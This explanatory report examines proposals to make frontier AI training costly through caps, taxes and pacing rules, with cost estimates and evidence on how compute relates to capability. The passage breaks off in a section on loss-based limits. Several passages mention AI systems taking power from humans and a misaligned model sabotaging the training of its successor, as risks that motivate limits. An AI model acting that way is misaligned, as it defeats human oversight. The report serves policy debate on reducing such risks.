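# Should frontier AI training be made deliberately expensive? Compute limits and their effect on consumer hardware

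## What is training compute, and what would it mean to make it expensive on purpose?

Training compute is the computing power a developer uses to train an AI model. It is a large expense for developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. It comes from physical chips, which outsiders can count more easily than talent or ideas. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to cap or tax this computing power so that dangerous capabilities arrive more slowly. Critics answer that such a policy would give up economic benefits, push development abroad and become less effective as training methods improve.

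The dispute centres on whether making frontier training expensive would slow dangerous capabilities without unacceptable drawbacks, and how it would affect consumer hardware now that builders of AI data centres and makers of phones, PCs and graphics cards are bidding for the same memory. Both questions depend on what compute is, what it costs and what developers do with it.

### Operations, speed and chips

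A model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Developers train it by repeatedly showing it data and adjusting the parameters to improve its output. The usual unit for this arithmetic is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. The size of a training run is its total FLOP. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast hardware works.

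*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. Running at that speed for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 FLOP. A run of that size would occupy about 530,000 A100s for a week, even if they all ran at top speed throughout.

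AI chips are processors designed to do enormous numbers of these operations in parallel. Nvidia designs about half of those sold, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the others. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading ones, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks industry trends. The most expensive part of such a chip is its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes mostly from three firms that also supply memory for phones and games consoles.

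Nvidia's H100, released in 2022 at about $34,000, has become the standard unit for comparing fleets of different chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) converts a fleet into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak rate at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s.

The H100 cost six times as much as Nvidia's 2016 flagship but did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has doubled roughly every two and a half years across generations. At that rate, if a policy doubled the price of compute and did nothing further, developers could buy as much compute per dollar after about two and a half years as they could just before the policy began.

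### What a training run costs

To turn a count of operations into money, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a short formula:

cost = total FLOP ÷ (chip FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a developer achieves, and the 3,600 converts seconds into hours. For example, a run of 10^26 FLOP might use chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, close to an H100 working with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so the run needs 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $139 million. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish the run in 29 days, and a cluster of 10,000 would take about 290 days at the same cost.

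The estimated cost depends heavily on the assumptions. For the Chinese-market version of the H100, which has slower links to memory and to other chips, Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% in the main phase of training and a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. With those ranges, the same 10^26 FLOP would cost between about $120 million and $560 million. Utilisation drops further in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at a task and the chips spend much of their time generating those attempts. Number formats also affect the cost. As a rough rule, halving the precision of the arithmetic doubles a chip's speed, which makes a fixed number of operations cheaper.

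When outsiders don't know how many FLOP a training run used, they can estimate its cost from chip-hours. Epoch AI did this for GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI released in early 2025. It estimated that training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends together gives $130 million, and the high ends about $1.2 billion. The range is wide even though GPT-4.5 is one of the better-studied models, so a government that wanted precise figures would need them from the developer or from the cloud company that rents out the chips.

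The price per chip-hour also changes without government action. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the rise in the first months of 2026 at about 30%, and names OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, as the most likely cause. That increase would raise the cost of the $139 million run to about $181 million. The price also depends on how a developer buys compute. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill for the third quarter of 2026 was $9.9 billion, according to Dina (2026), who cites the company's stock-market filing in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. About half of that went on short-term commitments, for which Anthropic paid significantly more than under its multi-year contracts. The company had spent $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing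 by 4x per year*. Higher prices alone evidently do not deter a buyer whose revenue is growing fast.

### Experiments, final runs and inference

The $139 million above pays for one final training run, which produces a finished model. Before that run, developers also spend a good deal on testing ideas at small scale, generating artificial training data, and training models they never release. Research compute is the computing used for all of this work and for the final runs. Running a finished model to answer requests or do work is called inference, and developers use the same kinds of chip for it.

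Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The figure for total research compute spending, about $5 billion, is based on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, as described by The Information and The New York Times. It includes a projection for the last quarter of the year and Epoch AI's guess about how OpenAI spread one cost over several years. Epoch AI also estimated the costs of the final runs, including GPT-4.5's.

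The evidence on two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, is better in one respect, because their research spending figures come from the documents they had to publish when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu again estimated the cost of the final runs themselves, at 22.6% of MiniMax's research compute spending between late 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, and 12.3% of Z.ai's between mid-2024 and mid-2025. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a single video model whose cost is very uncertain. Without that model's family, it falls to about 12%.

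These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, whether between runs or after a failed job. Still, all three companies spent most of their research budget on work other than final runs, even though each of the Chinese firms spent less than a twentieth of what OpenAI did.

Denain and Wu also looked for evidence that followers can use less compute on experiments by copying what has worked at the frontier. If they can, final training runs should make up a larger share of their research compute. This is true of MiniMax but not of Z.ai, so the evidence is inconclusive.

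The compute used in a final training run can therefore be a poor guide to a developer's effort. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI, while its spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

The split between research and inference is harder to determine because developers seldom disclose it. The 2024 estimate for OpenAI comes from the same investor documents, and the 2025 estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI also assembled 2025 figures for Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. Anthropic disclosed the newest split itself in its IPO filing, as Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

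| Developer and period | Research compute | Inference | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5bn | about $1.8bn | Epoch AI, from press reports of investor documents |
| OpenAI, 2025 | roughly half | roughly half | Epoch AI, from reported figures |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | Epoch AI, from press reports of year-end projections |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most of $8.9bn | under a third (estimate) | Downing, from the company's filing |
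| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142m | $38m | Epoch AI, from listing documents |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183m | $9m | Epoch AI, from listing documents |

The weakest rows are the 2025 figures for OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI derived Anthropic's inference bill from a reported profit margin. Epoch AI's analysis of whether AI companies can turn a profit used an inference share of 40% for OpenAI, but research may have taken more than half, based on the company's accounts. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* first made those accounts public. TechSpot reported that OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, against $7.5 billion for cost of revenue, which should include much of the inference. Both totals include things other than compute, so they cannot settle the split. But $10.59 billion of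 the research money went to Microsoft, a main supplier of OpenAI's computing, which is more than the entire cost of revenue. The 2024 figures for OpenAI also leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

The 2024 figures together imply that final runs accounted for around 7% of OpenAI's compute spending that year. A rule that limits only final runs would not legally restrict the other 93%, though a developer might have less reason to experiment if it could not then train the large model the experiments were for.

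### Five ways to raise the cost

Governments could make frontier training harder to afford in several ways, and each takes hold of a different quantity.

- A cap on single runs forbids any training run above a set number of FLOP.
- A cap on hardware limits the chip capacity that one actor may hold, in FLOP/s or H100-equivalents.
- A cap on research compute limits everything a developer spends on making models over a period, experiments included.
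- A compute tax adds a charge to chips, chip-hours or operations and forbids nothing.
- A data-centre moratorium stops the building of new data centres for a time, whatever their owners would have used them for.

A cap bans training runs above a set amount of compute, while a tax raises the price of all the compute it covers. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the $139 million run could go ahead at the same price, but a run twice as large would be illegal. If a tax doubled the price of a chip-hour instead, the first run would cost $278 million and the larger one $556 million, and any company with the money could do either. For Anthropic, the extra $139 million on a single run would be small compared with a quarterly compute bill of $9.9 billion, but taxing that whole bill at the same rate would have added another $9.9 billion for the quarter if the company had bought the same amount of compute. A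 broad tax would therefore fall mostly on experiments and inference unless the law exempted them, and exempting inference would require someone to check what rented chips are being used for.

A hardware cap slows training down. An actor with 10,000 chips can still complete the 10^26 FLOP run, but it takes nine or ten months instead of one and leaves no chips free for experiments in the meantime.

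The effect of a cap on runs or on research depends heavily on which compute the law counts. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large first phase in which a model learns from a mass of general data, because later adjustments used little compute by comparison when they wrote in 2024, and many different developers may repeat them on the same model. A recital in the EU's AI Act also includes later training and the generation of artificial data. Heim and Koessler were writing about thresholds that single out models for closer scrutiny, which is how lawmakers had used such counts up to then, and they advise against letting a FLOP count alone decide what a developer must do. A cap would rely on the count more heavily, since setting it somewhat too low would prohibit anyone from building a harmless model, rather than just subject that model to an unnecessary inspection.

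Enforcing a moratorium requires no such count, since an inspector can see whether a building is going up. It is also the least selective of the five, because a halt to construction would hold back other uses of AI compute along with frontier training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably had less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers, to the systems that choose advertisements and posts on social media, and to other uses such as image generation, biology and robotics.

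## Why might scarcer compute slow dangerous AI capabilities?

Supporters of compute limits expect some future models to be dangerous but can't say in advance which ones. Their argument for restricting compute anyway has five premises:

1. What a general-purpose model can do depends heavily on how much compute goes into making it.
2. Some of the abilities that come with more compute are dangerous.
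3. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.
4. Governments can control compute more easily than ideas, data or people.
5. Society can use the time gained to reduce the risk.

If all of this is true, a government can delay dangerous models without knowing which ones they are, by restricting the compute that every frontier model needs. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Aguirre (2023) calls for an indefinite hard limit on training compute. He argues that people can always build stronger systems later, but that once someone has built them "there is very unlikely to be any going back".

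### Compute and capability

The best evidence that capability depends on compute comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected training compute and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam for language models, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. A regression attributed differences in score to compute, improvements shared by the whole field, each developer's own techniques, and factors specific to individual models. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%.

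Compute accounts for most of the performance of frontier models. Its share was 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the earliest period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best in the latest. Frontier training compute grew about 5,000-fold in the data, while improvements shared across the field contributed a factor of 7.5.

The link between compute and scores is much weaker below the frontier. Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores, and among smaller models, some developers use compute up to 61 times more efficiently than others. The premise that capability depends on compute therefore holds fairly well for the models that supporters of limits worry about most, but it is a poor guide to what any particular smaller model can do.

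Mertens and colleagues calculated compute from each model's size and the amount of text in its training data, which leaves out reinforcement learning and inference. That omission matters more now that developers use much more of both. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, progress sped up on three of four measures at about the time this increase began. Both methods still need chips, but a limit that counted only pre-training would miss them.

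### Why better methods also need compute

Developers short of chips could put more effort into better methods. Whether that would make up for the lost compute depends on how much those methods help at small scale. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) set out to measure which improvements produced that gain and how much they help at small scale.

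They first changed one component of a small model at a time and measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same loss, the standard measure of a model's error in predicting text. Most components changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. At this scale, all the changes they tested together cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 compared with an older design. That is less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains, and both figures are far below 22,000.

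They then trained transformers, the 2017 design that underlies today's language models, and LSTMs, a leading earlier design, at increasing sizes. The LSTMs needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformers to reach an easy target for loss and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The researchers also compared the transformer with a version stripped of its later refinements, and the gap between the two hardly changed with size.

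A second improvement that depends on scale is a better way to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more data. Influential guidance from 2020 allocated too little to data, and a 2022 study corrected it. Using published formulas, Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the two approaches perform about equally at the scales for which the 2020 guidance was devised, but that the 2020 approach wastes more compute as budgets grow.

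Extrapolated to a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the switch to transformers is worth a factor of 352 and the better division of the budget a factor of 3.7. Everything else adds a factor of about 2.6, for a total of roughly 3,360. Because the gains multiply, the researchers compare them by their logarithms:

log(352 × 3.7) ÷ log(3,360) ≈ 0.88

They concluded from this that two scale-dependent changes explain 88% of the reconstructed gains. With a budget of 10^16 FLOP, the same methods would have produced only about a 20-fold gain.

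A limit on compute would therefore also deny developers much of the benefit of better methods. A developer confined to small runs would benefit far less from published methods than one with access to large runs. It would also have trouble finding the next big improvement, since a method that helps only at scale looks unremarkable in a small test. A cap at today's frontier would be less severe, because developers would keep the gains they already get at that scale.

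However, the extrapolation is very long. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the fitted trend starts at about a millionth of the 2023 budget. The two changes still made up most of the total when the researchers varied the measured difference in scaling by 25% either way. But they did not test improvements in data, their reconstruction is lower than the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5, and their analysis ends in 2023, before reasoning models. Developers well below the frontier have also done better than these results might suggest. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute major developers needed to reach a modest exam score fell 50-fold, though at budgets far larger than those in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

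### Dangers that are hard to forecast

The dangers themselves are harder to measure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists large-scale cyberattacks, new biological weapons and, most seriously, systems able to take power from humans permanently. Much of its evidence on the overall risk is expert opinion. In a 2023 survey it cites, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The survey shows that the worry is common among specialists, but it can't establish how likely the outcome is.

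Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric AI Governance*, argue that claims that an AI capability is dangerous should be weighed against what people can already do. Researchers have used computers to design drugs since the 1980s, for example, so a model that helps design a biological agent should be judged by how much it adds to existing tools. This is a fair test for misuse, but it is less relevant to models that can speed up AI research. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, also counts those models as dangerous because they could help produce more harmful successors.

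The evidence that abilities are hard to predict is stronger. Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, and models with equal loss tend to have equal abilities, even when those abilities would have been hard to predict, according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026). In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the rest, results were noisy, jumped suddenly, rose and fell, got worse with scale or showed no trend.

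Arithmetic in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, is a well-known example of a sudden jump in ability. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, reports that early versions scored close to zero until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for getting closer to the right answer. The article argues that people often care about all-or-nothing results, such as whether a self-driving car crashes.

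Still, some of the irregularity comes from how researchers run their tests. Lourie and colleagues found that performance on one set of common-sense questions scaled erratically in one study but followed a clean trend in another that used more answer choices. They think better techniques may make forecasts more reliable.

Unpredictability also makes it hard to choose a cap. Aguirre suggested in 2023 that about 10^25 FLOP, roughly the training compute of GPT-4, might mark the boundary between human-competitive and superhuman AI. One estimate cited by Gupta and colleagues puts Google's Gemini 1.5 at five times that amount, and few people would now call that model superhuman. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and conclude that governments should set the limit low.

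### Compute as a proxy for danger

Many critics object that compute is too poor a measure of danger to base rules on. In the best-known example, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) calls the thresholds governments had adopted by then shortsighted, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. She also points out that no model in use at the time met the US threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so the rule addressed the imagined risks of future models rather than existing harms.

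Small models can be good at sensitive tasks. Gupta and colleagues compare two systems that pick out objects in images, which is useful for both assessing building damage and military targeting. The system with 170 million parameters scored 81.7 on a standard test, while a general model with 3 billion scored 73.4. Conversely, a large model may pose little risk if it lacks dangerous skills or if society has good defences against them.

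Heim and Koessler, who support thresholds, accept much of this. Compute tracks loss, loss tracks capability and capability tracks risk, but each link is imperfect, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They argue that a threshold still works as a first filter if it only singles out models for scrutiny, and that it is easy to apply before training begins. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the leading language models have consistently used the most training compute, so new dangers will probably appear in such models first. A compute threshold would still miss a small specialised model, which would need separate rules.

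This reply works well for a duty to report or test a model, but much less well for a ban. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explicitly advises against using compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. Supporters of a cap therefore also need to argue that the worst outcomes would be irreversible and that tests on a finished model would come too late. Requiring permission for training above a certain size would stay closer to using compute as a filter, provided that officials could judge the risk beforehand.

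### Four properties of compute

Even a crude measure may be useful if governments can act on it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI.

- **Detectability.** Large clusters are hard to hide. The chips and their servers in one Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, before counting storage and cooling.
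- **Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and a chip busy with one job can't do another at the same time. A published method can spread without limit. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm, and failed.
- **Quantifiability.** Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed and memory. They have no comparable measure of a researcher's talent.
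- **A concentrated supply chain.** A few companies control essential steps in production. The Dutch firm ASML, for example, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips.

Their comparison also covers the finished model:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
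| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are Sastry and colleagues' judgements, and the advantages could weaken. Chip design, for example, is already less concentrated than manufacturing. Governments that find a data centre still can't tell what its chips are doing without reports from the owners or some form of monitoring, which could expose private or commercially sensitive information.

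Barnett worries most about the absolute number of chips outside known buildings. Even if nearly all chips are in known buildings, the rest could be enough for a secret training run, particularly if developers learn to train one model across many small sites. He also thinks a restraint lasting more than a few months would probably require restrictions on AI research. Scher and colleagues, including Barnett, propose such restrictions, checked partly through interviews with researchers. This weakens the claim that governments can regulate AI through compute without restricting research. However, if Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, a compute limit would itself slow research more than Barnett assumes.

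### Training and use

Governments usually regulate the harmful use of a product rather than its development. Supporters of compute limits want to act earlier because training a model takes far more chips than running it. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, according to Barnett, but a cluster of only a few chips can run a copy. An inspector looking for large data centres might therefore detect the training run but miss the copy.

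Some misuse also needs very little computing. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a model that designs a new pathogen. A single user might need the model only briefly, and the design could then spread without it. Rules that apply only to a developer's customers would not cover people who steal the model or dangerous use inside the company.

Once a dangerous model exists, deleting it may not help much. The leading open models take up around one terabyte, about as much as an ordinary laptop drive holds. Developers spread copies across many chips during training and save intermediate versions. Even with tamper-proof records, someone might extract the model by measuring physical signals from the hardware, and the developer could do this more easily than any outsider. A government could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved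 problem.

Restricting training is therefore most useful before anyone has made the dangerous model. Afterwards, governments would have to monitor small clusters too. Restricting training also does little about models that already exist, and according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), substantial danger is likely to come from training those models further or using them more heavily. Barnett partly answers this by arguing that if a model is dangerous only with a great deal of inference, the user may need a cluster so large that governments would already be monitoring it. Serving millions of customers also takes thousands of chips. Small-scale use of a model that is dangerous even without much inference would remain the hardest to control.

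### What the extra time is for

Scher and colleagues would use the delay mainly for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. They suggest lifting the limits only after the field has spent years solving such problems, which they expect could take decades. Governments would also need time to deal with unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. The law-journal article aims more modestly to let people prepare defences while only a few developers have the most advanced capabilities.

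The delay may be much shorter than decades. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone would last around six months before a Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the two countries without wider enforcement might gain a couple of years. They thought a five-year halt could reduce risk substantially but might still be too short.

AI companies hope to automate some alignment research. If that works, stronger models would help make AI safe, and a long halt would delay that help. Scher and colleagues allow that this might work if developers were far more cautious than they are now. They doubt it because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while more capable ones would be more dangerous if their own alignment had failed. The disagreement is about whether a model can be capable enough to do the research and still be safe to use.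 If it can, a compute limit that kept models below that level would slow safety research as well as dangerous capabilities.

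## Which limits have been proposed, and how strict are they?

The strictest proposed cap on the size of a training run is one-thousandth of the loosest. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, the largest run allowed would cost about $1.4 million under the strictest cap and $1.4 billion under the loosest. Other proposals would instead restrict how much of its compute a developer may use for research, or hold back development once models reach an agreed level of performance.

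### Bans on large training runs

Scher and colleagues propose the strictest cap. Their draft agreement would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which officials would monitor. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using current AI, but a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models.

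The agreement also has a hardware rule. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the line is far above an ordinary gaming PC. Whether it is low enough to protect the limits on training depends on how long 16 chips would take to reach them:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × chip FLOP/s × utilisation)

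An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP, six months to perform 10^23 and almost five years to perform 10^24. Using 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation would halve these times.

A small private cluster is therefore a poor way to break the outright ban. But its owner could exceed the monitoring threshold in under three weeks without breaking the hardware rule, and the limit on further training within months. Those two limits would work only if people obeyed the law or investigators found violations by other means.

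Scher and colleagues' cap is low, but some good models of the time were trained with not much more compute. They estimated that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, about 5 × 10^24. They also expected better methods and data to make a 10^24 FLOP model more capable, perhaps much more, by the time any agreement took effect. Governments could change the thresholds during negotiations or afterwards.

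*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists these thresholds beside those of three other proposals from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. The last column below adds the rental cost of the largest legal run, under the same assumptions as before.

| Proposal | Ban on runs above | Licence or monitoring above | Hardware limits | Cost of largest legal run |
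|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for further training | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s | $1.4 million |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | Not specified | Not specified | $14 million |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 | $1.4 billion |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^18 FLOP/s, ban above 10^20 | $1.4 billion |

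In Aguirre's 2025 proposal, licensing starts at the level he suggested in 2023 as a possible boundary of superhuman AI, and the ban starts at a hundred times that level. Miotti and colleagues would also require a licence for changes that make an existing model more capable, regardless of how many FLOP the changes use.

If the speed limit proposed by Miotti and colleagues covers training clusters, it is much tighter than the cap on runs. In 16-bit terms, the ban starts at the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s, which would need almost eight years to perform 10^27 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI's estimate of the chips and time behind GPT-4.5 implies between 1.2 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP at the same utilisation. That is below the cap on runs, but the cluster had at least four times as many chips as the speed limit would allow. Aguirre's limit is ten times looser, so a cluster of 100,000 H100s could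 reach 10^27 FLOP in about nine and a half months.

### How the caps compare with current models

Developers usually keep the compute behind their models secret, but on 4 December 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and some much less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that these included models that had advanced the frontier. The count covers both pre-training and reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in the thread that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models.

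A cap of 10^27 FLOP would therefore have stopped none of the models McCandlish was describing, since each used less than a tenth of that. McCandlish expects that lowering the regulatory threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would bring more Claude models under regulation, so a cap of 10^25 would probably have stopped some of them. A cap of 10^24 would ban new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which were already well behind the frontier by late 2026.

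California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to decide which models count as frontier models and trigger safety duties. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers since June 2026. This would be much milder than Al Ramiah and colleagues' cap at the same number, because a developer could still train a model above the threshold after meeting its obligations.

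Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks that as AI speeds up research, a developer under no restrictions might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP on one run. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on his argument, also reports his caveat that compute may still be the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need so much of it.

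Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, though it can't see their figures, so a cap that doesn't restrict Claude's training might still restrict a less efficient company's. That would be an odd result for a safety rule, and it is a good reason to consider limits on research compute as a whole.

### Limits on research compute

In the summer of 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter does not specify what governments should limit or by how much.

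A week later, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed several measures that the United States could adopt alone. The group, which forecasts AI development, suggests starting with a temporary pause if the danger is close. Companies could use their compute only to serve outside customers, and would have to leave any they couldn't sell idle. They would keep their revenue but have no compute for training.

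For a longer slowdown, the group proposes that companies devote at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and at least 25% to published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. A company could get around this limit by having a customer generate training data and send it back, so companies would also agree not to buy AI-generated data from outsiders or train on data from their customers.

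Publication is meant to spare auditors from deciding what counts as safety research. A company could still use the 25% to improve its models, but it would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. But a company might keep its best code out of the experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the safety research less useful. The group would start with a floor of about 5%, allow some redactions and raise the floor once the system produced useful safety work.

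Instead of these shares, a rule could let companies divide their compute as they liked but bar them from using a model in AI research until at least nine months after it finished training. In the group's modelling, progress under this rule is faster than under the compute shares at lower levels of capability and slower at higher levels. The rule would also delay when a misaligned model could sabotage the training of its successor. Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

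In the long run the group would prefer a ceiling on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as estimated by independent assessors. A company could then move faster if it had good evidence of safety. But nobody can measure such a risk that precisely. The group also accepts that companies would press the assessors for favourable estimates, and that a hostile government could abuse this system more easily than a rule based on a fixed share of compute.

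The group is confident that strong limits should begin around the time companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to impose strong limits now, but all support trying moderate ones.

Two of its researchers, Larsen and Dean (2026), have since proposed a simpler version in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would publish how they divide their compute, an independent auditor would check the figures, and the companies would then move compute away from work on capabilities. In their example, a company initially uses 64% of its compute for such work and 19% for serving customers. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities work at 15% of compute from January 2027 would add a year before an intelligence explosion, in which AI research by AI systems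 becomes rapidly self-reinforcing. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover and would use it to set up something more durable.

Any such cap needs a definition of capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose one that errs toward including too much, because companies would have an incentive to relabel their research. They note that the simplest workable definition would cover everything an AI company does, but they prefer a narrower one so that companies can still use compute for safety and for giving outsiders access to their models.

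Limits on shares are also weak because the amount of compute they allow rises with the developer's total. Cutting capabilities work from 64% of compute to 5% reduces it nearly thirteen-fold. But if a developer's total compute grew fourfold a year, the rate at which Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing, its capabilities work would be using as much compute as before the cut in less than two years.

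A cap on the total amount avoids this problem. Calero (2026), in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, proposes a hard limit on the total compute a company uses for research and development, with a progressive tax on its use below that limit. A further cap on single training runs would be a backstop against evasion. The hard limits are for dangers that may appear suddenly, such as misalignment or catastrophic misuse, and the tax is for social harms that grow gradually. Calero would also tax the use of the most capable models, to slow job losses.

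These limits would change as evidence came in. Calero argues that preparation is most valuable shortly before a dangerous ability arrives, when researchers can study models close to the ones they fear. A six-month pause well before then would mostly delay the same events by six months, and progress might be faster afterwards because of the overhang. A cap that rose slowly throughout the important period would give people longer to work with the relevant models.

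Calero's design comes closest so far to covering what developers actually use compute for, because most research compute goes to work other than final training runs. This wider coverage would require officials to know what a company's chips are doing every day, not just when it trains a large model.

### Limits on results

Leading developers have recently proposed measuring a model's abilities instead of the compute used to train it. If better methods can produce a stronger model with less compute, a fixed number of FLOP becomes a poorer guide to a model's abilities each year.

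Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests pre-training loss as the shared measure. Pachocki, who is OpenAI's chief scientist, would have developers agree on limits using loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Developers calculate this loss before reinforcement learning begins:

loss = −average of log(probability given to the correct next token)

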